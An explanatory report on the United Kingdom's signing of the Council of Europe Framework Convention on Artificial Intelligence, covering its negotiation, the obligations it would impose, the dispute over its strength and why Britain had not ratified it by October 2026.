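# The United Kingdom and the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence

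## What did the United Kingdom sign in Vilnius?

The United Kingdom signed the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which was the first legally binding international treaty on AI. States that join commit to keeping AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout their lifecycle, from design and training through use to retirement. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, opened the treaty for signature in Vilnius, Lithuania, on 5 September 2024, and the United Kingdom signed that day. By late October 2026 the United Kingdom had not ratified it, and the only ratification on record was the European Union's, so the treaty was not yet in force.

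### The Council of Europe and its treaties

The Council of Europe is a separate organisation from the European Union, as the law firm Hogan Lovells explained in *UK signs first treaty on AI and human rights*, though the two share a flag and are easily confused. All 27 EU states also belong to the Council, and Britain remained a member after leaving the EU.

The two bodies also make rules differently. The EU passes laws, such as its AI Act of 2024, which puts duties directly on the companies and public bodies that build or use AI systems. The Council of Europe drafts treaties, which bind only the states that choose to ratify them. The best known is the European Convention on Human Rights, which every member has joined and which the European Court of Human Rights oversees. Others have spread well beyond Europe. Rotenberg (2025), in *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human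 Rights*, counts 76 parties to the Council's cybercrime convention. The UK had signed 151 Council of Europe conventions, according to a written answer by the minister Baroness Chapman, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Council of Europe* (2025). She called them important for practical cooperation with European partners since Brexit.

A framework convention is an unusual kind of Council of Europe treaty. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, traces the choice of this form to a feasibility study of December 2020, which compared it with an ordinary convention. An ordinary convention would have imposed more concrete obligations and given rights to individuals, while a framework convention sets out broad principles and leaves each state considerable discretion over how to carry them out. The study favoured a framework convention because detailed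 rules for AI might be premature, more states would agree to be bound, and rigid rules might obstruct innovation. A state that ratifies still takes on legal obligations, and the preamble leaves room for later instruments on specific issues.

By signing, a government endorses the treaty and signals that it intends to join, but it does not yet take on the treaty's duties. To do that, it must ratify the treaty by depositing a formal instrument with the Council's Secretary General. Even then, the treaty is not binding until it enters into force, which under Article 30 requires five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. It enters into force on the first day of the month after three months have passed since the ratification that meets this threshold. If that ratification arrived on 10 March, for example, the three months would end on 10 June and the treaty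 would bind its first members, which it calls Parties, from 1 July. Ratification by the EU would count toward the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member of the Council.

### Five years of drafting

In May 2019 the Committee of Ministers, the Council's decision-making body, called for a study of whether a legal framework for AI was feasible. That September it set up a preparatory committee, the Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence. According to Hoxtell's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2025), the committee produced the feasibility study in 2020, held a public consultation in 2021 that drew 260 responses, and in December 2021 produced a paper setting out the possible elements of a treaty. One public British contribution from this stage is a primer on the feasibility study's main concepts, which the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute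 for data science and AI, published in June 2021.

A new Committee on Artificial Intelligence took over in January 2022 to negotiate the text. All 46 member states took part, along with the EU and 11 states from outside the Council: the United States, Canada, Mexico, Costa Rica, Peru, Argentina, Uruguay, Japan, Australia, Israel and the Holy See. Another 68 representatives of civil society and industry attended as observers. The committee met ten times between April 2022 and March 2024, but the first year produced little. The European Commission was still working on its own AI Act. Hoxtell learned from interviews that Commission officials deliberately slowed the talks until EU governments gave them a negotiating mandate in November 2022. Serious bargaining began in spring 2023.

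Much of the negotiation took place in a drafting group open only to governments and other potential Parties. Anonymous sources told the news site Euractiv that the United States had asked for this, according to Biometric Update's *NGOs critical of biometrics technology excluded from process*. Officials told Hoxtell that the closed group was quicker and more candid, since negotiating positions had been leaking. But it also meant that outsiders saw the key bargains late. Ævarsdóttir (2024), in *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed the text for the Council's Parliamentary Assembly, which is made up of members of national parliaments. She had attended several of the full committee's meetings and complained that the drafting group settled some final compromises, particularly on what the treaty would cover, too late for the full committee to analyse or debate them properly.

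The committee finished drafting the treaty in March 2024. In its April opinion, the Assembly asked for changes, including the removal of the exclusion for national defence. The Committee of Ministers adopted the treaty on 17 May 2024 with the exclusion still in it.

### Where Britain stood on private companies

A Conservative government represented the UK throughout the negotiations. The public record of what it argued for consists of only one leaked document, press reports and later interviews. Stoyanova asked the negotiating committee's secretariat for the preparatory papers and learned in April 2025 that these, including the positions of individual states, are not public.

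The leak, from September 2022, is the Council of Europe's *Compilation of Comments on the Zero Draft* (2022), which collects responses to the first full text of the treaty. The UK was one of seven member states to comment, and its submission fills about seven pages. The civil liberties group Statewatch published the papers with an article, *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, which describes the British comments as "initial official-level views", written while Boris Johnson was handing over to Liz Truss. Several other delegations asked for the treaty to cover the private sector, but the UK did not, and it worried about innovation and burdens on companies. Statewatch concluded that the UK's position seemed to match the American one.

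An omission is weak evidence for that. Statewatch also reported that the zero draft applied only to the public sector, but the scope clause that Stoyanova quotes covered AI activities by "public or private actors". Another comment in the same compilation may explain the mismatch. The Council's anti-racism commission regretted that the draft's stricter rules applied only to the public sector. If the draft already covered companies in part, a government had less reason to ask for their inclusion, and its silence is weaker evidence of what it wanted.

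The evidence is better for early 2024, when the talks nearly failed over how to treat companies. The EU wanted an "opt-out" design, in which the treaty would apply to private companies by default but a state could exempt itself. The United States wanted an "opt-in" design, in which the treaty would cover companies only if a state chose to include them. American negotiators said they could accept binding rules only for public bodies and companies working on their behalf.

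In several accounts, Britain sided with the United States over whether the treaty should cover private companies. Lamont (2024), in *The Council of Europe's draft AI Treaty*, lists the UK with Canada, Israel, Japan and the United States among the states that sought to limit the treaty to public bodies. The law firm Akin, in *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024), reported that the same five had threatened not to sign if the treaty applied to companies. Akin wrongly describes all five as observers. The UK was the only one that belonged to the Council of Europe and had a vote.

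These reports may well share sources. Global Partners Digital (2024), a civil society group that observed the talks, itself cited leaks and journalists' commentary when describing governments' positions on the issue. Hoxtell's study is stronger evidence because it draws on interviews about the negotiations, and it also reports that Canada, Japan and the UK backed the American position on companies. It therefore seems safe to say that the Conservative government wanted companies left out by default, but it is much less certain that it would have refused to sign.

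The final text is close to that preference. The treaty applies in full to public authorities and to private actors working for them. For all other companies, each state must address the risks but may choose how, and it must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies.

### 5 September 2024

The Labour government elected in July 2024 signed the convention two months later, having taken no part in the negotiations. Shabana Mahmood, the Lord Chancellor and Justice Secretary, signed for the UK at an informal conference of Council of Europe justice ministers. Six other member states signed that day (Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Norway, Moldova and San Marino), as did Israel, the United States and the European Union. *The European Commission signs historic Council of Europe Framework Convention*, a notice from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), records that Commission vice-president Věra Jourová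 represented the EU, and that Canada, Japan, Mexico, Uruguay and the Holy See sent representatives but did not sign. France, Germany and the other EU states did not sign separately because the EU signed on their behalf. The UK was therefore by far the largest European country to sign in its own name.

The British government announced the signing in a press release, *UK signs first international treaty addressing risks of artificial intelligence* (2024), which described three "over-arching safeguards". On human rights, it promised appropriate use of people's data, respect for their privacy and protection from discrimination by AI. On democracy, countries would take steps to prevent AI from undermining public institutions and processes. On the rule of law, they would have to regulate AI-specific risks and protect their citizens from harm. The government also said the UK had played "a key role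 in the negotiations" but did not describe that role.

The government wrote that once the treaty is ratified and in effect in the UK, "existing laws and measures will be enhanced." It committed to working with regulators, local authorities and the devolved administrations (the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland) as ratification went ahead. It gave no date for ratifying and, in the release on its website, did not name any law that would change. The Law Gazette, which covers the legal profession, reported an example from the Ministry of Justice that day: parts of the Online Safety Act, the 2023 statute on harmful content online, would better tackle the risk of AI using biased data and producing unfair outcomes. The Law Gazette did not explain how the treaty would bring this about.

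Ministers soon sounded more cautious. Hansard (2024), the official report of Parliament, records that the science minister Lord Vallance answered questions in the House of Lords on 15 October 2024. He stressed that the convention creates no new human rights, and agreed that the UK could apply it without new red tape. His remarks are compatible with the press release, since a government can enhance a law by enforcing it better or issuing guidance, but they gave little support to reading "enhanced" as a promise of new legislation. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records that in June 2026 the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones quoted the press release's phrase back to the government when he asked when the UK would ratify.

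A note at the end of the press release mentioned that the King's Speech, which sets out a government's legislative programme, had confirmed plans for "highly-targeted legislation" on the most powerful AI models. In the October exchange, the Liberal Democrat Earl Russell asked whether that bill would implement the convention. Vallance replied that the government would bring the convention before Parliament "in the usual way", which would not happen overnight. He said the bill was "a different proposition" and would apply only to the limited number of companies at the forefront of AI.

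### First reactions

The legal profession initially welcomed the treaty. Nick Emmerson, president of the Law Society, which represents solicitors in England and Wales, told the Law Gazette that it was a significant milestone and a promising start. He urged the UK to take a leading role in shaping the agreements that follow.

Other commentators, several of them quoted in Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights*, doubted that the signatories had committed themselves to much. Lawyers at Bird & Bird expected the treaty to have limited impact because it has no strict enforcement criteria, only a duty on governments to report what they have done. Nick Reiners, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, thought the treaty was less binding than its signatories claimed because it leaves states a choice over how to treat private companies, and that the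 exception for national security weakened it further.

The Labour peer Lord Browne asked Vallance how the convention would affect firms that supply facial recognition software, which he called "much flawed", to the Home Office and the police. Browne understood the treaty to let states choose how to apply its principles even to private actors working at the state's behest, but Article 3 applies the full set of obligations to private actors acting on behalf of public authorities. Vallance likewise said that the convention covers the public sector, including "when using the private sector", and that there is an obligation to consider how to take other private activity into account.

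## What would the convention require of the United Kingdom?

If the United Kingdom ratified, it would have to ensure that AI activities are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and report on how it does so. The treaty largely lets the state choose how to do this. Under many of its articles, a Party is to "adopt or maintain" measures, and existing measures can count as much as new ones, according to the treaty's official explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024). A measure can be a statute, guidance, an internal procedure or case law.

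In principle, the UK could comply without passing a new law, but it could not assume that it already complies. Article 1 ties the required measures to the severity and probability of harm, and the drafters expected each state to assess those risks before deciding whether its existing rules are enough. They prepared their commentary alongside the text, and Stoyanova treats it as an important guide to what the articles mean, although it is not an authoritative interpretation.

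### Which systems and which bodies

Article 2 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The negotiators took this definition from the OECD, which had revised it in November 2023. The definition excludes simpler software that only follows rules written by people. It would cover a model that has learned from past benefit claims which new ones to flag as suspicious, but not a program that calculates payments from a fixed formula. A state can make the definition more precise in its own law but cannot narrow its scope.

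Under Article 3, the treaty covers activities in the lifecycle of AI systems that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. How much of it applies depends on who is acting. Public authorities, and private actors working on their behalf, must comply in full. The drafters understood "public authority" to include public bodies at every level, from ministries to local councils, as well as private persons exercising official powers.

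The treaty would apply to a police force's use of facial recognition software, which Lord Browne asked about, no matter who wrote the software, because a police force is a public authority. The drafters also included work under a contract with a public authority, and public procurement more generally. It is less clear which suppliers this covers. A company that runs the cameras for the police is acting on their behalf, but a company that designs one product for both police forces and supermarkets may not be. Stoyanova says the meaning of "acting on behalf" may be disputed.

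### The choice over private companies

For other private actors, Article 3 requires each state to "address risks and impacts" in a manner that conforms with the treaty's object and purpose. According to the drafters, a state must have measures in place to deal with the risks, not just acknowledge them. Those measures may be administrative or even voluntary, so the duty is binding but does not necessarily require legislation. Lord Vallance's answer to Browne, in the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2024), made the duty sound like one only to consider these actors' activity.

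A state can meet this duty by applying Chapters II to VI of the treaty, which contain the substantive duties described below, to the activities of private companies, or by taking "other appropriate measures". Either way, the treaty binds the state and affects companies only through the state's actions. A state can later change the choice it has declared.

Stoyanova finds the two options hard to tell apart, because both let the state choose its own measures. The difference may matter most when other Parties review a state's record. They could ask a state that chose the first option how it implements each article in the private sector, whereas a state that chose the second would need to show only that it addresses the risks in line with the treaty's general purpose.

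As of 23 October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* recorded declarations on this point from Norway, the European Union and Ukraine, but none from the UK.

- **Norway** declared at signature that it would apply Chapters II to VI to the activities of private actors. It added no qualification.
- **The EU** made the same choice when it ratified in May 2026, but said it would carry it out through its AI Act. Other EU law may also contribute.
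- **Ukraine** declared in May 2025 that it would take other appropriate measures. It did not say what they would be.

Norway's and the EU's declarations therefore differ more than they appear to. The AI Act reserves many of its duties for "high-risk" systems, and Stoyanova shows that a system used in a sensitive area can fall outside that category, for example if it performs only a narrow procedural task. How well the EU's approach protects people will depend partly on how regulators interpret such exceptions. Ukraine's declaration gives other governments almost nothing to assess until Ukraine submits its first report as a Party.

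Beyond this choice, a state has little room to adjust its obligations. Article 34 permits only one reservation, for federal states whose central governments cannot bind their regions. The UK is not a federation, so it could not use this reservation. Article 32 would let it specify the territories to which the treaty applies, but the drafters thought that excluding part of a state's own territory would need a valid reason.

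### Security, defence and research

A Party need not apply the treaty to AI activities related to protecting its national security interests, whether an intelligence agency or a contractor carries them out. Those activities must still respect international law, including human rights law, and the state's democratic institutions. An intelligence agency could therefore be exempt from the treaty's rules on risk assessment, for example, but would still have to comply with the European Convention on Human Rights. Any interference with people's rights would need a legal basis and usually have to be necessary and proportionate.

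The treaty covers ordinary policing unless national security is at stake. It would cover police use of facial recognition to find shoplifters, but might not cover use of the same cameras to look for a suspected foreign agent. Ævarsdóttir pointed out in her review of the draft that the duty to report does not extend to the national security exemption. Other Parties might therefore never learn how often a government relies on it.

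The convention excludes national defence entirely. The drafters took the wording of this exclusion from the Council of Europe's founding statute, which keeps defence out of the organisation's remit. When Lord West asked Vallance about weapons with no human between sensor and shooter, Vallance confirmed that the convention does not apply to military matters. He pointed to an international forum on responsible military AI that the UK had co-hosted that September.

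The treaty also exempts research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A laboratory experiment would normally be exempt, but a trial of a prototype on passers-by in a shopping street probably would not. The drafters expected a system to comply in principle once it became available for use, including in its design and development.

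### Rights, democracy and the seven principles

Article 4 requires measures to ensure that AI activities are consistent with the human rights obligations a state already has. The drafters call this an obligation of result, meaning that states may choose their methods as long as the outcome conforms with those obligations. Stoyanova thinks this is confused, because under human rights law, whether a harm counts as a breach depends on whether the state knew or should have known of the risk and whether it took reasonable steps. The 2020 feasibility study had called for spelling out what existing rights mean when AI is involved, and Stoyanova argues that Article 4 fails to do so. It could have specified, for example, that the right to a fair trial includes a right to challenge evidence obtained with an AI system.

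Article 5, on democracy and the rule of law, is worded more softly. A state must have measures that "seek to ensure" that AI is not used to undermine democratic institutions, judicial independence or access to justice. It must also seek to protect fair access to public debate and people's ability to form opinions freely. The state can again choose which measures to use. The drafters suggest cybersecurity against foreign interference in elections, or steps against disinformation. They add that the article does not alter existing standards on free expression.

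Articles 7 to 13 set out seven principles. Article 6 requires each Party to implement them in a manner appropriate to its own legal system.

| Principle | What the state must do | What it may choose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human dignity and individual autonomy (Art. 7) | Have measures to respect both | The form those measures take |
| Transparency and oversight (Art. 8) | Ensure adequate requirements for each context and risk, including for identifying AI-generated content | Labelling, watermarking or other methods; how to balance openness against trade secrets and security |
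| Accountability and responsibility (Art. 9) | Ensure that someone is answerable for adverse impacts | Civil, criminal or administrative liability, or other mechanisms |
| Equality and non-discrimination (Art. 10) | Have measures with a view to ensuring equality, and others aimed at overcoming existing inequalities | How to do so within its existing equality obligations |
| Privacy and data protection (Art. 11) | Ensure protection of privacy and personal data, with effective safeguards | Existing data protection law or new rules |
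| Reliability (Art. 12) | Take measures, "as appropriate", to promote reliability and trust in outputs | Technical standards, certification or security requirements |
| Safe innovation (Art. 13) | Nothing firm: the treaty calls on states to enable supervised testing, "as appropriate" | Test environments known as sandboxes, special guidance or assurances about enforcement |

The drafters wrote that the duty on equality requires a state not only to forbid less favourable treatment but also to have measures to overcome structural and historical inequalities. However, they left states to do this in line with their own existing obligations, so the duty would not necessarily change much in a country that already has such measures.

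Earlier drafts gave people more specific protection than the final text. Stoyanova found that the first two, from 2022 and early 2023, contained rights for "AI subjects", including a right to human review. The July 2023 draft dropped most of these but kept a right to know when one is dealing with an AI system and, where appropriate, the option of dealing with a human instead. The final text replaces the right to know with a duty on states to "seek to ensure" notification, and omits the option of dealing with a human.

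Chapter VI also requires states to implement the treaty without discrimination (Article 17) and to take due account of the needs of children and people with disabilities (Article 18). They must seek to ensure public consultation on important questions about AI (Article 19) and encourage digital literacy (Article 20). The treaty does not reduce existing rights, and states may offer more protection than it requires (Articles 21 and 22).

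### Remedies for people affected

Article 14 requires accessible and effective remedies for human rights violations that result from AI, to the extent that a state's international obligations already require remedies. The state must ensure that relevant information about systems that could significantly affect human rights is documented and that authorised bodies can obtain it. If police detain a man after a facial recognition system wrongly matches him to a watchlist, he should, where appropriate, receive this information in enough detail to contest a decision that the system made or "substantially informed". He must also have an effective way to complain to a competent authority.

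Article 15 adds that where a system significantly affects human rights, people must have effective procedural safeguards under applicable law. The drafters gave human review of decisions as an example. Ævarsdóttir wanted human review written into the article, but the final text does not mention it. The article's separate notification duty would probably cover chatbots on government websites, though it would not cover police work that notification would defeat.

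Each state decides what "significantly" and "substantially" mean, consistently with its human rights obligations. A government could argue that, because an officer had looked at both photographs, the match did not substantially inform the decision to detain the man. If that were right, the duty to give him enough information to contest the decision would not apply.

### Managing risk

Article 16, the treaty's most detailed duty, requires each state to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures must take account of context, severity and probability, continue throughout the lifecycle, and include monitoring and documentation. Considering the views of people whose rights are at stake, and testing systems before first use and after significant changes, are required only "where appropriate".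 A state may set risk categories in regulation, leave assessment to the organisations that build or run the systems, or combine the two. It may also concentrate on certain types of system.

The same article requires each state to assess the need for a moratorium, a ban or other measures for uses that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The state decides both whether a use is incompatible and what to do about it. A government that did not consider live facial recognition incompatible, for example, would not have to assess whether to ban it. The first draft set out levels of risk, some of which would have led to bans, but the negotiators had removed them by January 2023. Ævarsdóttir proposed a duty to set up mechanisms for bans or limits, but the treaty does not include that either.

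To help with these assessments, the Council of Europe has developed a voluntary method called HUDERIA, short for a risk and impact assessment from the point of view of human rights, democracy and the rule of law. As the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) describes it, the method has four elements:

1. **Context-based risk analysis.** A team looks for risk factors in a system's purpose, design and planned use, and maps the harms that might follow. It rates each harm by its scale, scope, reversibility and probability, then decides how much further work the system needs.
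2. **Stakeholder engagement.** The team consults people whom the system may affect, to check and add to its picture of the harms.
3. **Risk and impact assessment.** It examines the potential harms in more detail.
4. **Mitigation plan.** It decides how to prevent or reduce them, gives people access to remedies where appropriate, and arranges for later reviews.

HUDERIA has no legal force, and the Council does not intend it as a guide to interpreting the treaty. Users can change the order of its steps or adopt only parts of it. A Party could use another method entirely, provided it met the requirements of Article 16.

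Britain's contribution to HUDERIA is easier to document than its role in negotiating the convention. The Council of Europe's preparatory committee asked the Alan Turing Institute to draft the original proposal, which the institute submitted in September 2021. *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework for AI* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2022) is the published version. A later Council of Europe outline suggested basing HUDERIA largely on this work, and *Introducing the HUDERIA* (Pak, 2024) records that the institute advised on the drafting in 2022 and 2023. The institute also helps write the practice case for the Council's *HUDERIA Academy*, a training programme built around a two-day exercise. None of this commits the British government to using HUDERIA, but a British local authority or company could use it now, without waiting for ratification.

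### Reporting and oversight

Article 26 requires each Party to establish or designate at least one effective mechanism to oversee domestic compliance. It must act independently and impartially, with the necessary powers, expertise and resources. A state can give the task to existing regulators, share it among several or create a new body. The drafters also allowed for oversight units within government bodies, provided they work with sufficient independence. Ævarsdóttir wanted the treaty to guarantee powers to investigate and to act on complaints, but the final text doesn't specify the powers.

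Each Party must report to the Conference of the Parties within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on what it has done about AI in the public and private sectors (Article 24). The Conference, a body of government representatives set up by Article 23, can identify problems, recommend how to interpret the treaty and help settle disputes, but its recommendations are not binding. It must adopt its own rules within a year of the treaty's entry into force, though the treaty sets no timetable for its meetings. Article 25 requires Parties to cooperate and, as appropriate, to exchange information about AI's risks and benefits.

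Article 23 contains no means of compelling a state to do anything, so Browne understated its weakness in calling its enforcement procedures "somewhat vague". The treaty creates no court or penalties, and it gives individuals no way to complain to an international body. If two Parties disagree about its meaning, under Article 29 they must negotiate or find another peaceful way to settle the dispute.

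### The dispute over the treaty's strength

Many of the objections date from the last weeks of negotiation, in March 2024, and Ævarsdóttir collected them in her review. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, warned that such general and "largely declarative" provisions would lead states to apply the treaty in different ways. The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions objected to phrases such as "seek to ensure" and "where appropriate", and to the separate treatment of private companies. A body representing international NGOs questioned the national security exemption, arguing that if the treaty creates no new rights, there is no reason to exempt security agencies from it.

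The main argument for flexible wording is that it lets states with different legal systems join. Ævarsdóttir called the arrangement for private companies "à la carte" and the security exemption unjustified, but she thought a treaty open to the whole world needed room for different legal traditions. She expected reporting and peer pressure to raise standards over time.

But the treaty could have provided flexibility in another way. Campaigners had told the US government that, if parts of the treaty conflicted with American law, it should seek an exception for itself instead of weakening the text for everyone. Ævarsdóttir would also have accepted a treaty that covered companies by default and let a minority of states opt out. The final text gives every state the choice, including those that were ready to accept more.

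The results so far only partly support the flexibility argument. By 23 October 2026 the treaty had 21 signatories, according to the Dutch Treaty Database, including the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay, which is a wide reach for a European organisation's treaty. But none of those five had ratified it, so it is not yet clear that softer wording has persuaded any state outside Europe to accept binding duties.

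Stoyanova argues that the convention's duties can be strong even though they are abstract. The AI Act is more precise, but its categories give companies and public bodies exceptions to argue over. The convention's general duties apply whether or not a system is high-risk, although some of its specific safeguards depend on a significant effect on human rights. She also expects its principles to help courts develop human rights law. The European Court of Human Rights often draws on other Council of Europe treaties when it interprets the European Convention on Human Rights, and its judgments bind the UK. When she wrote in 2025, however, the Court had not yet ruled on harm caused by an AI system. The closest cases concerned mass surveillance and, in *Glukhin v Russia* (2023), facial recognition.

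## Why has the United Kingdom not ratified, and what would it take?

Ministers say that there is no serious obstacle to ratification, but that they have a lot of preparatory work to do and have not settled how far the convention will apply to the private sector. In February and June 2026, peers asked for a date and did not get one. The parliamentary stage can take less than two months, so it cannot explain a delay of more than two years.

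### The count in October 2026

Governments have kept signing the convention, but almost none has ratified it. On 23 October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories and one ratification, which the EU had deposited on 15 May, and a Council of Europe leaflet gives the same totals. Eleven of the 21 signed after the Vilnius conference, from Montenegro in November 2024 to Albania in June 2026.

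| Group | Signatories | Ratifications | Still needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Council of Europe member states | 15: Albania, Andorra, Armenia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Norway, San Marino, Switzerland, Ukraine, United Kingdom | 0 | At least 3 |
| States outside the Council | 5: Canada, Israel, Japan, United States, Uruguay | 0 | None, but one could supply the fifth ratification |
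| European Union | 1 | 1 | None |

The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force and was four short. At least three of those four must come from Council of Europe members, and those three will probably have to come from outside the EU, since the EU acted on behalf of its 27 member states. Of the Council's 19 other members, 15 have signed.

British ratification would supply one of the three required from Council of Europe members, but the treaty would still need three more ratifications, two of them from Council members. If the UK, Norway and Iceland ratified, and Japan then provided the required fifth ratification on 20 January 2027, the treaty would enter into force on 1 May, after the three-month wait. If the UK instead ratified after the treaty entered into force, its own three-month wait would start when it deposited its instrument of ratification.

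No other state had ratified either, so the UK is not lagging behind them. The EU signed on the same day as the UK and took 20 months to ratify. The European Parliament gave its approval on 11 March 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), and the EU deposited its instrument two months later at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău, Moldova. But the EU already had the AI Act, which it named as its means of applying the treaty to companies, while the UK has no equivalent statute.

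### From signature to ratification

In the UK, a treaty changes domestic law only if Parliament puts its terms into legislation. Governments normally make any necessary legal changes before they ratify, because otherwise the country could be in breach of the treaty on the day it took effect. Ministers could skip this step if they concluded that existing law already met the convention's requirements.

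Next, under the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010, a minister lays the treaty before Parliament with a memorandum that explains its provisions and the reasons for ratifying. Parliament then has 21 sitting days to object. Only days when both Houses sit count, so the period usually lasts five or six weeks, or longer if it runs into a recess. Neither House can amend the treaty, and the Act does not require a debate or a vote. If neither House objects, the government may ratify.

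The House of Commons has more power over ratification than the House of Lords. If the Commons votes against ratification, a minister who still wants to go ahead must explain why, and a further period of 21 sitting days begins. The Commons can vote against ratification again in each new period, so in principle it could delay ratification indefinitely. If only the Lords objects, the minister can ratify after publishing an explanation. A government with a Commons majority would be unlikely to lose a Commons vote on ratification.

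Finally, the government deposits its instrument of ratification with the Secretary General of the Council of Europe. The UK made no declaration on private companies when it signed, so it would have to make one at this point under Article 3 of the treaty, in the text published by the Council of the EU.

Most of the time between signing a treaty and ratifying it is spent on work done before the treaty reaches Parliament. The UK signed the Council of Europe's cybercrime convention in November 2001 and ratified it in May 2011. It signed the Council's convention on violence against women in June 2012 and ratified it in July 2022, after Parliament had extended the courts' power to try certain offences committed abroad. Two cases are too few to establish an average, but they show that a two-year wait is not unusually long.

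### Devolved governments and territories

The UK government can ratify without the consent of Scotland, Wales or Northern Ireland, because it is responsible for international relations. But the devolved governments control many of the public bodies that would have to comply. The Scottish Government, for instance, is responsible for hospitals, schools and policing. If a Scottish health board used an AI system without the safeguards the convention requires, the UK would be accountable to the other Parties.

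Ministers would therefore need to know before ratifying whether the rules in each nation were adequate. If they were not, the devolved legislature could change them. Westminster could also do so, but by convention it does not normally legislate on devolved matters without that legislature's consent. The government promised in 2024 to work with the devolved administrations. No minister has blamed them for the delay in the exchanges described below.

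The government would also have to decide whether to include the Crown Dependencies (Jersey, Guernsey and the Isle of Man) and overseas territories such as Gibraltar and Bermuda. They are not part of the UK, but the UK conducts their international relations. Article 32 lets a state add territories later, so a territory that needed more time would not have to delay ratification. The EU and Ukraine have made territorial declarations. Ukraine's excludes Russian-occupied areas until Ukraine regains control of them.

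### The legal effect of signing

Signing does create one legal obligation. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement that sets the general rules for treaties, a state that has signed subject to ratification must not do anything that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. The obligation lasts until the state ratifies or makes clear that it does not intend to join. The United States made this clear in 2002, when it told the United Nations that it would not join the International Criminal Court, whose founding treaty it had signed.

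The obligation is narrow. It does not require the UK to ratify the convention. The UK also does not yet have to carry out the convention's own duties, such as designating an oversight body or reporting to other Parties. Someone harmed by an AI system could not sue in a British court on the basis of the signature.

The convention leaves so much to each state that a breach would probably have to be drastic. A law that removed every legal remedy for human rights violations involving AI might be a breach, but regulating AI slowly almost certainly would not be.

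### What ministers have said about timing

Lord Vallance said in October 2024 that ratification would "not happen overnight". He expected "wide consultation and consideration in Committee" when the government laid the treaty before Parliament, according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament. He did not name any legal or political problem. In reply to another question, he said that new measures should not restrict innovation, but that companies also needed some guidelines to give them certainty.

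By March 2025, the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones was asking how the government would amend UK law, what extra resources and powers regulators would get, and how it would monitor AI's effects on vulnerable groups. Hansard's *European Convention on Human Rights* (2025) also records him quoting a Ministry of Justice report that repeated the promise to enhance existing laws after ratification. His questions were reasonable, because the usual practice is to make any necessary changes before ratifying. Ministers may have thought the law already met the treaty's minimum requirements and planned improvements beyond them, but the government has not said so.

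Ministers continued to speak warmly of the convention in early 2026. On 29 January, Baroness Lloyd, a minister in the business and science departments, told the Lords that the UK had "shaped the passage" of it. Her speech, in Hansard's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), did not mention ratification, and she declined to speculate about further AI legislation. Five days later, Clement-Jones quoted her praise to the government and asked when the UK would ratify the treaty and how it planned to implement it. Lord Leong's reply for the government, in Hansard's *AI Superintelligence* (2026), listed international bodies the UK works with, including the Council of Europe, but answered neither question.

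Kanishka Narayan, then the junior minister for AI, gave the fullest explanation on 25 February 2026, when the Conservative MP Sir Desmond Swayne asked him whether anything was preventing ratification. Narayan was giving evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of MPs and peers. The exchange appears in the committee's *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), a transcript that witnesses and members had not yet had a chance to correct.

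Narayan said he saw "no significant obstacles" to implementing the convention, because it largely involves countries applying their existing human rights rules to AI. But he called the necessary programme of work "pretty extensive", given the treaty's "sweeping" scope. Both statements could be true, because checking how AI is used across the police, the health service, the benefits system and local councils would be a large job even if each part needed only small changes. Narayan did not say what the programme consisted of, when it would finish or whether it included new legislation, so his answer does not show how much progress the government had made.

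Swayne then asked how the government would extend its obligations to the whole private sector. Narayan replied that officials were still working out how to fit the commitment into existing law and a "primarily sector-led" regulatory system. It was "still an open question" whether the result would be the expansion Swayne described.

The treaty requires each Party to address the risks from private companies but lets it choose how. The UK must declare its choice by the time it ratifies, so this is the only unresolved issue ministers have named that would directly prevent ratification.

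The UK could make the declaration quickly. Ukraine said in one sentence that it would take "other appropriate measures", and the UK could do the same, relying on its existing regulators. It would be harder to establish whether those regulators cover the risks well enough for the declaration to be accurate. At the same hearing, Dame Chi Onwurah, a Labour MP, recalled that a Commons committee had asked in 2023 for an analysis of gaps in AI regulation. In June 2026 Baroness Lloyd again gave no date, but said that the convention allowed sector-led regulation.

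### Other possible explanations

The government's slow progress on AI legislation may be part of the reason. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, pointed out that it had still not introduced a dedicated AI bill more than two years after the King's Speech of July 2024. The Joint Committee wants such a bill to give full effect to the convention. ECNL, a European civil society organisation, similarly asked for faster ratification and a flexible framework covering AI across sectors in its submission to the committee's inquiry, *Innovation thrives when rights come first*.

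But the missing bill explains the delay only if ministers believe they need new legislation to comply. They have not said they do, and Vallance described the proposed bill and the convention as separate matters. If the government thinks existing law is sufficient, it could ratify without waiting for a bill.

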